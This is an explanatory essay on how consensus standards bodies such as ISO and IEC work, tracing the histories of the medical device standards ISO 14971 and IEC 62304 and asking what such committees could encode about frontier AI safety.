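# What consensus standards bodies can and cannot encode about AI safety

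## What a consensus standard is and what it can contain

A consensus standard is a technical document that a recognised standards body approves after its members have settled or voted down objections. Consensus standards set paper sizes and screw threads. They also cover the safety of medical devices, including the accuracy of glucose meters and how a company looks for hazards in a ventilator. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write international standards, CEN and CENELEC write European ones, and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) writes standards for medical equipment in the United States.

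An international standard is voluntary and has no legal status unless a regulator requires it, as NIST, the US government's standards agency, points out. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts let medical device makers meet many legal requirements by following standards, and the European Union has taken the same approach for part of its 2024 AI Act. The long record of medical device standards can therefore help us judge how much about AI safety a committee could write down.

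### Standard, consensus and safety

The formal definitions come from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO first published in 1976. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe prepared that edition, mainly to help remove trade barriers, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (1996). The FDA uses the Guide 2 wording on its *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* web page, defining a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. These can apply to activities or their results, so a standard may govern how a company works, how its product performs, or both.

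Consensus, in the same vocabulary, is "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take all views into account and reconcile them, but it need not reach unanimity. The current Directives governing ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) define sustained opposition as a view that someone voices at a minuted meeting and that an important part of the interests concerned continues to hold. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned. It must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it need not succeed, and the objector can appeal but has no veto.

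As an example of how to combine its terms, ISO/IEC Guide 2 also defines a safety standard as one concerned with "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The main difficulty is the word "unacceptable", because someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and the definition doesn't specify who.

### From proposal to final vote

Suppose makers of home ventilators want an international standard for a new type of machine. ISO normally waits for such a request. An industry or consumer group takes it to the national member, which takes it to ISO, according to *Developing Standards within ISO* by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member.

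The proposal goes to the committee for the field. Countries that take an active part in the committee are its participating members, or P-members, and they must vote on its proposals and drafts. They have twelve weeks to vote on the ventilator proposal, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least four of those in favour promise to send experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more P-members. The board that oversees all technical work can lower that minimum where only a few countries have the relevant industry or knowledge.

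A working group of these experts then writes a working draft and revises it until its members reach consensus. The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies get eight weeks to comment, which the chair can extend to sixteen, and the committee must respond to every comment. The committee circulates revised drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, or until the committee abandons or defers the project. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. The chair can also skip the committee draft stage after checking that the experts agree.

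Next comes the enquiry, a twelve-week vote open to every national body, including those that never joined the committee. Many national bodies also publish the draft at this point and invite comments from anyone. The draft has to meet two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments. A country that objects to a draft on principle therefore has to give a technical reason for its vote to count.

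When only P-members vote, the second condition means that a draft needs three-quarters of the votes to pass. If 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second, because 9 of 30 is more than a quarter. If ten countries outside the committee also voted in favour, the draft would pass, since 9 of 40 is 22.5%.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which nobody may make technical changes. The ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, and most of the remaining time goes to drafting and argument. The *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook*, from a business group called the Enterprise Engagement Alliance, puts the average for the whole process at three years.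 That is a weak source, but the figure is consistent with ISO/IEC's deadline. ISO/IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A committee can study an immature technology for up to two years before the 36 months begin. If members cannot settle their technical differences in time, the committee may publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document, while it continues to seek agreement.

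### Who takes part and who pays

National bodies cast the votes and are responsible for taking account of all the relevant interests in their countries. They usually do so through a mirror committee, a national group that follows one international committee, reads its drafts and decides how the country will vote. In the United States, AAMI runs many of these groups for medical devices. However, the experts a country appoints to the international working group act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country. An engineer at a device company can therefore help draft a clause as an individual and later help decide her country's vote on it.

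Other interests can also take part. ISO says consumers are represented through Consumers International, a non-governmental organisation, and through consumer representatives on national committees. Outside organisations with the closest form of liaison can comment, appoint experts and propose new work, but cannot vote.

ISO and IEC count experts' time and travel in the total cost of a standard, along with the dues that fund their Geneva offices, but they do not pay the experts. The expert's employer usually bears the cost of that time. A manufacturer can treat it as a business expense, while a patient group, university or regulator has to find the money. *Optimizing Standards for Regulatory Use* (2018), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, found that its members' participation in ISO and IEC committees was uneven because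 they lacked time and people. In the same guidance, the regulators credit the consensus process with keeping any single party from having disproportionate influence. The voting rules support that view for countries, but they do much less to balance the mix of people who have time to write the text.

Public money fills some of the gap in Europe. According to the European Commission, the StandICT fellowship programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts in information technology standards, which comes to roughly €8,000 each. The Commission also gives grants to the European standards bodies, partly to hire experts where skills or interests are missing.

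### Seven kinds of content

Standards bodies often sort whole documents by type. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), lists terminology, testing, product, process and interface standards, among others. A single medical standard often mixes several of these types, so sorting the contents of standards is more useful than sorting whole documents.

| Kind of content | What it settles | Medical example |
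|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What words mean | Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Process | What the maker must do | A software developer investigates every reported fault by a set procedure |
| Documentation | What the maker must record or supply | A reusable surgical instrument comes with instructions for cleaning and sterilising it |
| Test method | How to measure a property | Testers compare a home glucose meter with a laboratory analyser, using blood from at least 100 people |
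| Pass mark | What result is good enough | At glucose levels of 100 mg/dL or more, 95% of the meter's readings fall within 15% of the laboratory value |
| Design solution | How to build the thing | The connector on a feeding tube has a shape that does not fit an intravenous line |
| Acceptability criterion | How much remaining risk is low enough | A ventilator may go on sale only if its chance of a fatal failure lies below a stated figure |

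A performance standard needs a pass mark to establish whether a test result is acceptable, and a test method because laboratories using different methods could disagree about the same device. The FDA finds standards most useful in its reviews when they are complete performance standards for specific devices. A process standard instead sets out activities to carry out and record, and a company can follow it faithfully and still make a poor product.

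Regulators generally prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In an example IMDRF takes from the ISO and IEC drafting rules, a design requirement is that a table have four wooden legs, while a performance requirement is that its top stay level and at its original height under set tests of strength and stability. The performance requirement leaves room for better tables. Design requirements are still useful where parts from different makers must fit together or, as with the feeding tube, must not.

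The pass mark and the acceptability criterion are easy to confuse. A glucose meter that meets the 95% mark will still mislead some patients, and a few of them may inject the wrong dose of insulin. Deciding whether the meter's benefits to everyone else make that harm tolerable requires a judgement about values as well as measurement. A committee can make that judgement itself and build it into the pass mark without stating it, or it can leave the judgement to someone else. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves the criterion to the manufacturer.

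The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021) prescribe separate verbal forms for requirements, recommendations and permissions. A company that claims conformity with a standard must meet its requirements, marked by "shall", but can ignore its recommendations, marked by "should". Even the requirements tend to follow settled practice, because regulators expect a standard to reflect the "state of the art". IMDRF takes this to mean what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution available. A young field may have little such practice to write down.

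### Three ways to give a standard legal force

The FDA examines a standard and decides whether manufacturers may declare conformity with it to meet a legal requirement, a process called recognition. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognize a standard. The agency aims to answer within 60 days, publishes its reasons, and may recognize all, part or none of the document. A company that declares conformity can usually submit less test documentation, but companies may instead show that they meet the requirement in another way.

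European law links standards to legal requirements through a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law, and the result is called a harmonised standard. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the product has to show that it falls short. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it loses the presumption.

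A regulator can also make a standard compulsory by copying its text into a regulation or by citing it there, which is called incorporation by reference. The FDA has incorporated ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical device makers, in this way. A committee of volunteers has then in effect drafted part of the law, although the regulator chose to adopt the text and usually cites one dated edition.

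All three routes depend on conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets the standard. The maker or an outside body may do the checking. Both look for what the standard contains, so a hazard that the committee left out can go unexamined.

### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes within months, and a few companies build nearly all of them. These companies' main safety documents are safety frameworks, which they write and publish themselves, rather than documents from standards bodies. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Many frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer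 commits to stronger safeguards or to holding a model back. In the table's terms, a threshold needs a test method and a pass mark, and deciding where to set it involves an acceptability criterion. At present the company that builds the model usually supplies all three. The harmonised standards now in preparation for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

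Whether a committee could do better depends on what committees have achieved elsewhere, which can be assessed by asking four questions about any standard. The first is who wrote it and who paid for their time. The second is what it specified under each of the seven kinds of content, and the third is what it left for the manufacturer or the regulator to decide. The fourth is how it affected safety. This is the hardest to answer because a certificate shows only that a company met the standard, and a device that meets every clause can still harm patients.

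## ISO 14971 and the dispute over who decides what risk is acceptable

ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer must identify, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of a medical device. It applies to every kind of device and lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2010 the European Commission objected that EU law did not give manufacturers that much freedom. The dispute continued until the EU replaced the law, after lobbying by the national standards bodies.

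### From EN 1441 to the 2019 edition

Three European directives, from 1990, 1993 and 1998, legally required device makers to analyze risks. According to Jos van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022), the directives required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible but gave little guidance on how to manage them or which remaining risks were acceptable. Hovestadt's *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* describes how a European standard, EN 1441, developed together with the directives. It appeared in 1994 and covered only risk analysis, which meant finding hazards and estimating risks from available information.

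ISO's committee on quality management for medical devices and IEC's subcommittee on medical electrical equipment then set up a joint working group, known as JWG1. The group lightly edited EN 1441 to produce ISO 14971-1, published in 1998. It had planned further parts on evaluating and controlling risks but decided that one document would work better. That document, the first edition of ISO 14971, came out in 2000. An amendment in 2003 explained the reasons for its requirements, and a second edition followed in 2007.

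According to a working group member's account, Greenlight Guru's *Sneak Peek Into the ISO 14971 Revision Process* (2018), every ISO and IEC member committee that voted on the 2000 and 2007 editions of ISO 14971 voted in favour, and no other standard is known to have achieved this. Approval needed only three-quarters of the votes.

The third edition began with a routine review in 2016, when some national bodies asked for clearer explanations. The board that oversees ISO's technical work gave the revision to JWG1 and instructed it not to change the risk management process. *ISO 14971 Ed.3*, a note from Japan's device regulator, PMDA, dates the project's approval to November 2016, the draft for the enquiry vote to May 2018, the final draft to February 2019 and publication to December 2019. The revision therefore took 37 months, even though the process was to stay the same. JWG1 added definitions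 of "benefit", "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and "state of the art", and moved most of the annexes into a guidance report, ISO/TR 24971, which a committee can update without revising the standard.

### Who wrote it

Van Vroonhoven convened the working group for the 2019 revision while a senior manager for standardization at Philips Healthcare, according to Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*. Thirty-six representatives from sixteen countries came to the group's London meeting in April 2018. There seems to be no public count of how many worked for manufacturers, regulators or hospitals.

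The best substitute is the American mirror group, because AAMI prints the names and employers of its members. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the US edition of the standard, lists 58 people. Thirty-six worked for manufacturers and 13 for consultancies. The other nine were an FDA official who co-chaired the group, a member from a Defense Department blood programme, two academics, and five people from testing, research and pharmacopoeia organisations. Nobody represented a hospital or a patient group.

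The proportions had barely changed in two decades. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2000) lists 27 members, of whom 16 worked for manufacturers, one for the FDA and one for Duke University Medical Center.

These lists describe one country's group, and other countries may have had a different mix. Regulators elsewhere did take part, since PMDA staff attended the international meetings. Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) lists associations of doctors and private hospitals, the health ministry and several manufacturers' associations on the Malaysian committee that recommended the 2007 edition. But the international text was already finished when the committee recommended it, and Malaysia adopted it word for word.

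The introduction to ISO 14971 lists doctors, healthcare organisations, governments, industry, patients and the public as stakeholders, and acknowledges that each may place a different value on the acceptability of a risk. It then gives the manufacturer, which it describes as "one of the stakeholders", the task of judging which risks are acceptable.

### The process, step by step

Under ISO 14971, the top management of a company that makes home ventilators must first define a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable. The project team uses the policy to write acceptability criteria for the new ventilator and puts them in a risk management plan. Writing the criteria down first makes it harder to adjust them later to fit the results. A note in the 2000 edition says that these criteria "will do much to determine the ultimate effectiveness" of the whole process.

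The team then describes the ventilator's intended use, including the patients, the users and the setting, along with any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It lists the characteristics that affect safety and looks for hazards. The standard uses three terms here that people often confuse:

- A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the ventilator, one hazard is the loss of breathing support.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The power cord comes loose at night, the worn battery runs flat, and a patient who cannot breathe unaided is connected to a machine that has stopped.
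- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The patient may suffer brain damage or die.

One hazardous situation can lead to several harms. If a carer wakes quickly, the patient may suffer only a minute of breathlessness. The team has to consider the milder outcomes as well as the worst one, because a minor harm that happens often can be a larger risk than a rare death.

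The team can estimate the probability and severity of each harm using records from similar devices, simulation or expert judgement. It then compares the estimate with the criteria in the plan. Many companies use a chart of severity against probability, but van Vroonhoven stresses that the criteria cannot consist of a chart alone and must also take account of regulations and other standards.

If the risk is too high, the company must control it, and the standard ranks the options. Safe design comes first, such as a power connector that locks into place. Protective measures come next, such as a backup battery and an alarm. Information for safety comes last, such as an instruction to test the battery every month. The company must verify that each measure is in place and works, and check that it creates no new danger, such as a backup battery that could overheat.

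The team evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures, against the same criteria. If it is still too high and further control is not practicable, the company may weigh it against the ventilator's medical benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the company has to redesign the ventilator, restrict its use or abandon it. The team also considers all the residual risks together, because many small ones can add up to a large one.

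Before launch, the company reviews whether it has carried out the plan. Once the ventilator is on sale, the company must actively collect information from users, suppliers and similar products. If a new hazard turns up or an earlier estimate proves too low, it reassesses the risk and may have to act on machines already in people's homes. It records the results of all this work in a risk management file. Under the 2000 edition, an assessor checks compliance with most requirements by inspecting this file.

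### A worked example with two manufacturers

The standard allows a company to split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that it then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm, P.

Suppose the ventilator stops while a patient depends on it once in every 50,000 nights, and that one such failure in 20 causes serious injury. Ten thousand patients use the machine every night, which comes to 3.65 million nights a year. (These figures are invented, as are those for the two companies below.)

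- P = 1/50,000 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000 per night
- 1/1,000,000 × 3,650,000 nights = 3.65 serious injuries per year

Company A accepts a probability of serious injury of up to 1 in 100,000 per night. The estimate is a tenth of that, so under the ISO text A can record the risk as acceptable and do no more about it. Company B makes an identical ventilator but accepts no more than 1 in 10 million, so it has to reduce the risk. It fits a second battery, which cuts P1 to one in a million and the probability of serious injury to 1 in 20 million per night, or about one injury every five and a half years.

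Both companies conform to ISO 14971. Each set a policy, wrote down criteria, estimated the risk, applied the criteria and kept the records. Yet if each has 10,000 patients, A's ventilators will seriously injure about three and a half more people a year than B's.

A's freedom is limited because its criteria must take account of regulations, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. If a standard for home ventilators called for a second battery, A would struggle to defend leaving it out. Companies therefore have the most discretion over risks that no such standard or regulation covers.

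The choice of units can also change how a company classifies a risk. Van Vroonhoven notes that a company can express probability per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population. For a patient who uses the ventilator every night, one injury per million nights is about 1 in 2,700 per year. A company that calls anything rarer than 1 in 100,000 "improbable" could apply that label to the nightly figure but not to the yearly one.

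The estimates may also be wrong. If carers often sleep through the alarm and P2 is really 1 in 5, the machines will injure between 14 and 15 people a year, and A's ventilator will still meet A's limit. Software faults are hard to include in this calculation because there is no agreed way to estimate how often they will occur. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304.

### The Commission's seven objections

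In October 2010, a broad majority in a regular review of the 2007 edition favoured keeping it unchanged. The following month the Commission raised a formal objection to several harmonised standards, including the European version of ISO 14971. It questioned how far a company that followed the standard should be presumed to conform to the essential requirements, the safety rules in the directives.

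As a result, CEN published a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), known as EN ISO 14971:2012. It left the ISO text unchanged and added revised annexes, one for each directive. The annex for the main directive lists seven points on which the standard "deviates or might be understood as deviating" from the law.

| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | EU law, as the annex interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
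| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | The manufacturer must take every risk into account |
| Acceptability | The manufacturer sets the limit | The manufacturer must reduce all risks and weigh them against the benefits before applying any limit |
| Where to stop | As low as reasonably practicable, which can include cost | As far as possible, with no room for economic considerations |
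| Weighing risk against benefit | Optional, for risks that exceed the manufacturer's limit | Compulsory, for individual risks and for all risks together |
| Control options | Use one or more, and stop once the risk is acceptable | Use all of them, unless a further one would not improve safety |
| Safe design | "Inherent safety by design", without a definition | "Inherently safe design and construction" |
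| Information for users | Counts as a way to control risk | Earns no credit for reducing risk |

The third point caused the most argument. The ISO guidance used "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, for a middle region between risks too small to matter and risks nobody should accept. The 2000 edition divides practicability into technical and economic parts, and defines the economic part as the ability to reduce a risk without making the device "an unsound economic proposition". The guidance adds that manufacturers should normally reduce major risks even at considerable cost, and that cost counts only to the extent that it affects human health. A company could still use economic practicability to argue that a second battery was too expensive for the few injuries it would prevent, but the annex ruled that argument out.

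The second point would have changed more. Under the annex, Company A would have to keep reducing the risk for as long as that was possible, even though one injury per million nights was already within its own limit. But the annex did not define "possible", and a third battery would make the ventilator slightly safer still, as would a fourth.

The same annexes report that the authorities strongly recommended the standard, so the Commission was not trying to stop its use. The authorities said that, in their experience, the standard led to better compliance with the law, but the annexes give no figures to support this.

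### The committee and industry reply

In ICON's *Which risk management principles are right for medical devices?*, working group member Jeremy Tinkler describes an impasse between JWG1, which blamed the differences on imprecise wording in the directive, and the Commission, which held that only the directive's wording mattered. The Commission had the stronger legal position, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only as far as it matches the legal text.

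The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) gave a fuller reply. Notified bodies are organisations that European governments designate to assess devices before sale. Of the paper's 18 contributors, six came from such bodies and twelve from manufacturers or their trade associations. Three worked for Philips, including van Vroonhoven.

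Their best legal argument came from the 1993 directive. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, states that "reducing" risk should be interpreted to take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The recital was in the directive from its first publication, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law left no room for economic considerations. However, it does not settle who should set the limit of acceptable risk, and it allows cost to be considered only where protection remains high.

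The contributors also argued on practical grounds that strict reduction "as far as possible" gives manufacturers no stopping point and could make devices too expensive for many patients. They proposed that a company could stop once it had met a harmonised standard with specific risk controls for its type of device or, if none existed, another recognised standard. Without either, it could rely on historical data, medical practice and the state of the art, and explain its criteria in the file. It could also stop when further measures would not improve safety.

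This advice would have been useful to an engineer, but it restored much of the discretion that the annexes had taken from manufacturers. The group told manufacturers to treat a risk as acceptable if death or serious deterioration in health was unlikely, without defining "unlikely". The annexes had barred companies from applying any such criterion before they had reduced the risk as far as possible. The group also said that manufacturers must not trade safety for business interests, but accepted that economic considerations would always be relevant to decisions.

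The group's answer on user information was more convincing. It counted a warning to test the battery every month as a risk control because the warning can prevent a failure. It agreed that companies should not claim to reduce risk by stating that the ventilator may fail despite every precaution, since that statement doesn't prevent anything.

The Commission did not accept the paper, whose cover describes it as guidance only. Only manufacturers selling in Europe had to deal with the annexes, since the 2007 edition could be used elsewhere without them. Neither Tinkler nor the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group names a device that became safer, or one that patients lost access to, because of the annexes.

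### The settlement of 2017

The EU ended the impasse in 2017 by adopting the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which replaced the directives for most devices. Tinkler credits lobbying by national standards bodies for the new law's reflection of the principles of ISO 14971. Van Vroonhoven writes that it is more accurate to say the EU's requirements moved into line with the standard than the reverse. Both men worked on the standard, so they had reason to see the outcome as a vindication.

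The Commission's phrase survived, though. BSI, the British standards body, confirmed in a webinar answer in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) that the directives and the new regulations all require companies to reduce risks as far as possible. The point at which they may stop has changed. In ICON's *ISO 14971*, Tinkler calls the new arrangement a "work-around" in which a manufacturer satisfies the MDR by reducing risks as far as possible while maintaining the balance between benefit and risk.

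Under this rule, Company A would have to add the second battery to the ventilator if it prevented injuries without making the machine less useful, even though the risk already met A's own limit. The company could leave out a fourth battery that made the ventilator too heavy to move around the house. The rule is harder to apply to price, because a company might argue that an expensive ventilator reaches fewer patients and so does less good. That argument would bring cost back into the decision as a question of benefit.

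The 2019 edition allows this rule without imposing it worldwide. A manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk can now include whichever principle local law requires, whether "as far as possible" or "as low as reasonably practicable". Van Vroonhoven explains the latter as "technically feasible in practice", which omits the economic half of the definition in the 2000 edition. The 2019 edition also requires every manufacturer to weigh the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. This partly addresses the Commission's fourth point, although weighing each individual risk remains optional.

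Van Vroonhoven concludes that no deviations remain between the 2019 edition and the MDR's risk management requirements. The Commission's conduct is better evidence that the dispute had ended. By July 2022, nearly twelve years after the objection, it had listed the European version, with a 2021 amendment, in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard under the MDR. Under that version, manufacturers still wrote the criteria for acceptable risk.

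### Why the committee left the limit out

This history helps explain the unanimous votes of 2000 and 2007. Countries with different laws and attitudes to risk could all approve a text that required companies to set a limit without specifying one, but a figure would have given them something to disagree about. This is an inference, since there is no sign that JWG1 ever voted on a figure. JWG1 may also have left out a limit for a purely practical reason, since ISO 14971 covers everything from thermometers to heart valves and no single limit would suit them all.

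The heart valve standard, ISO 5840, suggests that the variety of devices is only part of the reason. Its committee dealt with one type of product and could have set a numerical limit on risk. According to Tinkler, the 2005 edition instead called for companies to make risks broadly acceptable or as low as reasonably practicable. By 2012 the standard had dropped that wording and simply required a risk management programme that followed ISO 14971. Committees do set numbers for things a laboratory can measure, such as the accuracy of glucose meters, but they seem much less willing to state how many injuries are tolerable.

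The Commission did not state a number either. Someone still has to decide when a manufacturer has done enough, even under "as far as possible", which sounds stricter than "as low as reasonably practicable". The dispute was largely about what that decision could take into account and who had the authority to make it. A standards committee could not settle the question of authority, because its members had no mandate to decide what risks European patients should tolerate. Legislators had that mandate and used it to write a principle into law, which they left companies to apply device by device.

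Value judgements can also enter a standard through its vocabulary. In 2021 ISO and IEC set up a task force to agree on a common understanding of risk for all sectors, based on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, a risk can be good or bad and depends on what an organisation is trying to achieve. A delayed product launch counts as a risk, whereas ISO 14971 concerns harm to people, property and the environment. The medical sector refused to give up its patient-centred definition because it was already part of healthcare regulation, and ISO and IEC dropped the plan in well under the three years they had allowed.

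The first edition of ISO 14971 defined risk evaluation as a judgement about acceptable risk "based on the current values of society". It did not require the manufacturer to ask anyone outside the company what those values were. The 2019 edition requires top management to consider known stakeholder concerns when setting its policy on acceptable risk, but a company can still set that policy without consulting patients.

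## IEC 62304: a standard for how medical software is developed

IEC 62304 is a process standard that sets out what a company must do and record when it develops and maintains software for medical devices. It applies to code inside a machine, such as a ventilator's controller, and to programs that are medical devices themselves, such as one that analyses scans. Companies must use it together with ISO 14971. The usual argument for regulating the development process begins with a series of accidents in the 1980s.

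### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced overdoses in Texas and Washington State to two programming errors.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target between the beam and the patient. In Texas, an operator who chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could leave the strong beam on with no target in its path. In Washington State, the software used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the machine's position. One byte holds 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned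 to zero and the software skipped the check.

An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar editing error, but it had separate protective circuits, so the error only blew fuses. AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Yet AECL's first safety analysis did not cover the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, another account of the case. The analysis did put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. After the second overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch, modified the hardware and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

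Leveson later pointed out that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software. Leveson and Turner thought the coding errors were unusual. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as failing to provide for a condition the system would meet in use. They regarded good basic software engineering as a minimum that would not prevent every error. A process standard can enforce that minimum, but a team can follow every step and still correctly implement a mistaken requirement.

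### From IEC 601-1-4 to the 2015 amendment

IEC 601-1-4, published in 1996, covered electrical medical equipment with programmable parts. It required makers to follow a defined development life cycle and keep a risk management file. IEC later renumbered it 60601-1-4 and in 2005 moved its subject matter into the general standard for medical electrical equipment.

An American committee thought that this approach started too late. A risk analysis means little if the developers have not written down what the software should do, or if nobody controls changes to it. For AAMI's *Medical device software* (2001), known as SW68, the committee therefore cut a general software standard from 1995, ISO/IEC 12207, down to the minimum set of activities it thought medical software needed.

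The committee also wanted SW68 to shorten FDA reviews while still ensuring safe software. The agency had indicated that software standards might reduce the material that companies had to submit before selling a device.

SW68 applied all its requirements to software that could cause a hazard or that controlled a risk, and only some of them to other software. The committee's examples of devices whose software might be harmless included surgical lamps and digital thermometers. The thermometer is an odd choice, because SW68 also told companies to consider harm from misleading information, and a thermometer that reads low can hide a fever. AAMI warned that even the full set of requirements might not be enough for software that could kill or seriously injure someone.

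IEC 62304 followed in 2006. A joint working group wrote it, with members from the two committees behind ISO 14971: IEC's subcommittee on medical electrical equipment and ISO's TC 210. The group based it on SW68 and replaced the two groups of software with three safety classes, according to the background notes in AAMI's 2016 US edition, *Medical device software*. It also left out SW68's software validation activity, which confirms that the software meets its users' needs and suits its intended use. Companies have to look to other standards for validation.

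The 2015 amendment gave manufacturers a way to show that software written before the standard existed could comply with it. It also changed how they assign safety classes.

### Who sat on the American committees

The table sorts members by employer, using the lists in SW68 and in the US edition of the amended IEC 62304. It leaves out alternates, and a few employers are hard to classify.

| Employer | SW68 (2001) | Amended IEC 62304 (2016) |
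|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 17 | 29 |
| Consultancies | 3 | 9 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 0 |
| Hospitals and hospital systems | 0 | 3 |
| FDA | 1 | 1 |
| Other organisations | 2 | 5 |
| None given | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

Hospitals had gained three seats by 2016, but patient groups still had none. Manufacturers' share fell from 68% to 58%, while consultancies and hospitals each gained six percentage points. Some of the consultants had worked for manufacturers. Sherman Eagles, who co-chaired both groups, worked for the device maker Medtronic in 2001 and for a software consultancy in 2016.

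The other co-chair on both occasions was John Murray of the FDA, who also sat on the first committee's six-member executive board. A second FDA official, Donna-Bea Tillman, was an alternate in 2001 and had joined a consultancy by 2016. AAMI states that the participation of federal staff does not amount to government endorsement, but an FDA official did help lead a committee that aimed to reduce what FDA reviewers had to read.

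Like the ISO 14971 lists, these cover only the American groups. Industry also had a formal role in shaping the American position on the international text. When IEC was developing the 2006 edition, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, ran the US advisory group to the IEC subcommittee. AAMI provided the subcommittee's international secretariat.

### What developers must do

A company that follows IEC 62304 plans its project, writes requirements, and designs the software's overall structure and then its details. It codes and verifies the individual units, tests them together, tests the whole software system and releases it. The order is flexible because the standard doesn't prescribe a life-cycle model, nor does it prescribe the names or format of documents. A company may skip a requirement that contains the words "as appropriate" if it documents a justification.

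Alongside development, configuration management tracks the exact version of every component, and software risk management examines how the code could contribute to a hazardous situation. IEC 62304 gives maintenance the same importance as development because many incidents in the field involve servicing or maintenance, including unsuitable updates.

The amount of work depends on the safety class. The table gives the amended rules in simplified form.

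| Class | What the software could lead to, after allowing for safeguards outside it | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or none with an unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, testing of the whole system, version control, maintenance and problem resolution |
| B | An unacceptable risk of injury that is not serious | Class A work, plus a documented architecture, verification of each unit, integration testing and software risk analysis |
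| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Class B work, plus a detailed design for every unit and stricter criteria for accepting its code |

Class C applies until the company assigns a class. A company can divide its software into parts and give them different classes if it can show that a fault in one part will not affect another.

The stricter criteria for class C code include the sequence of events, memory overflows and boundary conditions, where relevant to the design. In the Therac-25, one error depended on the timing of an operator's edits and the other on a counter that ran past its limit. A careful class C review could plausibly have caught both, though nobody can know whether AECL's reviewers would have.

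#### Software of unknown provenance

Few companies write all their own code. IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for two kinds of component. One is generally available software not developed for the medical device, such as a commercial operating system. The other is older software without adequate records of how it was developed. The Therac-25 contained code that AECL had reused from earlier machines, and any of it without such records would have counted as SOUP.

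The company must record the name, maker and version of each component that is software of unknown provenance (SOUP). For classes B and C, it must also specify what it needs the component to do and evaluate any list of known faults the supplier has published. It doesn't have to find out how the supplier developed the component, which would often be impossible. The company cannot avoid the other requirements by declaring its whole software system to be SOUP.

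#### Problem resolution

A problem report records any actual or potential behaviour that a user or other interested person believes to be unsafe, unsuitable for the intended use or contrary to the specification. The company must investigate the report, inform the relevant parties, control any resulting change to the software, and verify that the problem is solved. It must also look for trends across reports and, for software already on the market, decide whether it must take regulatory action.

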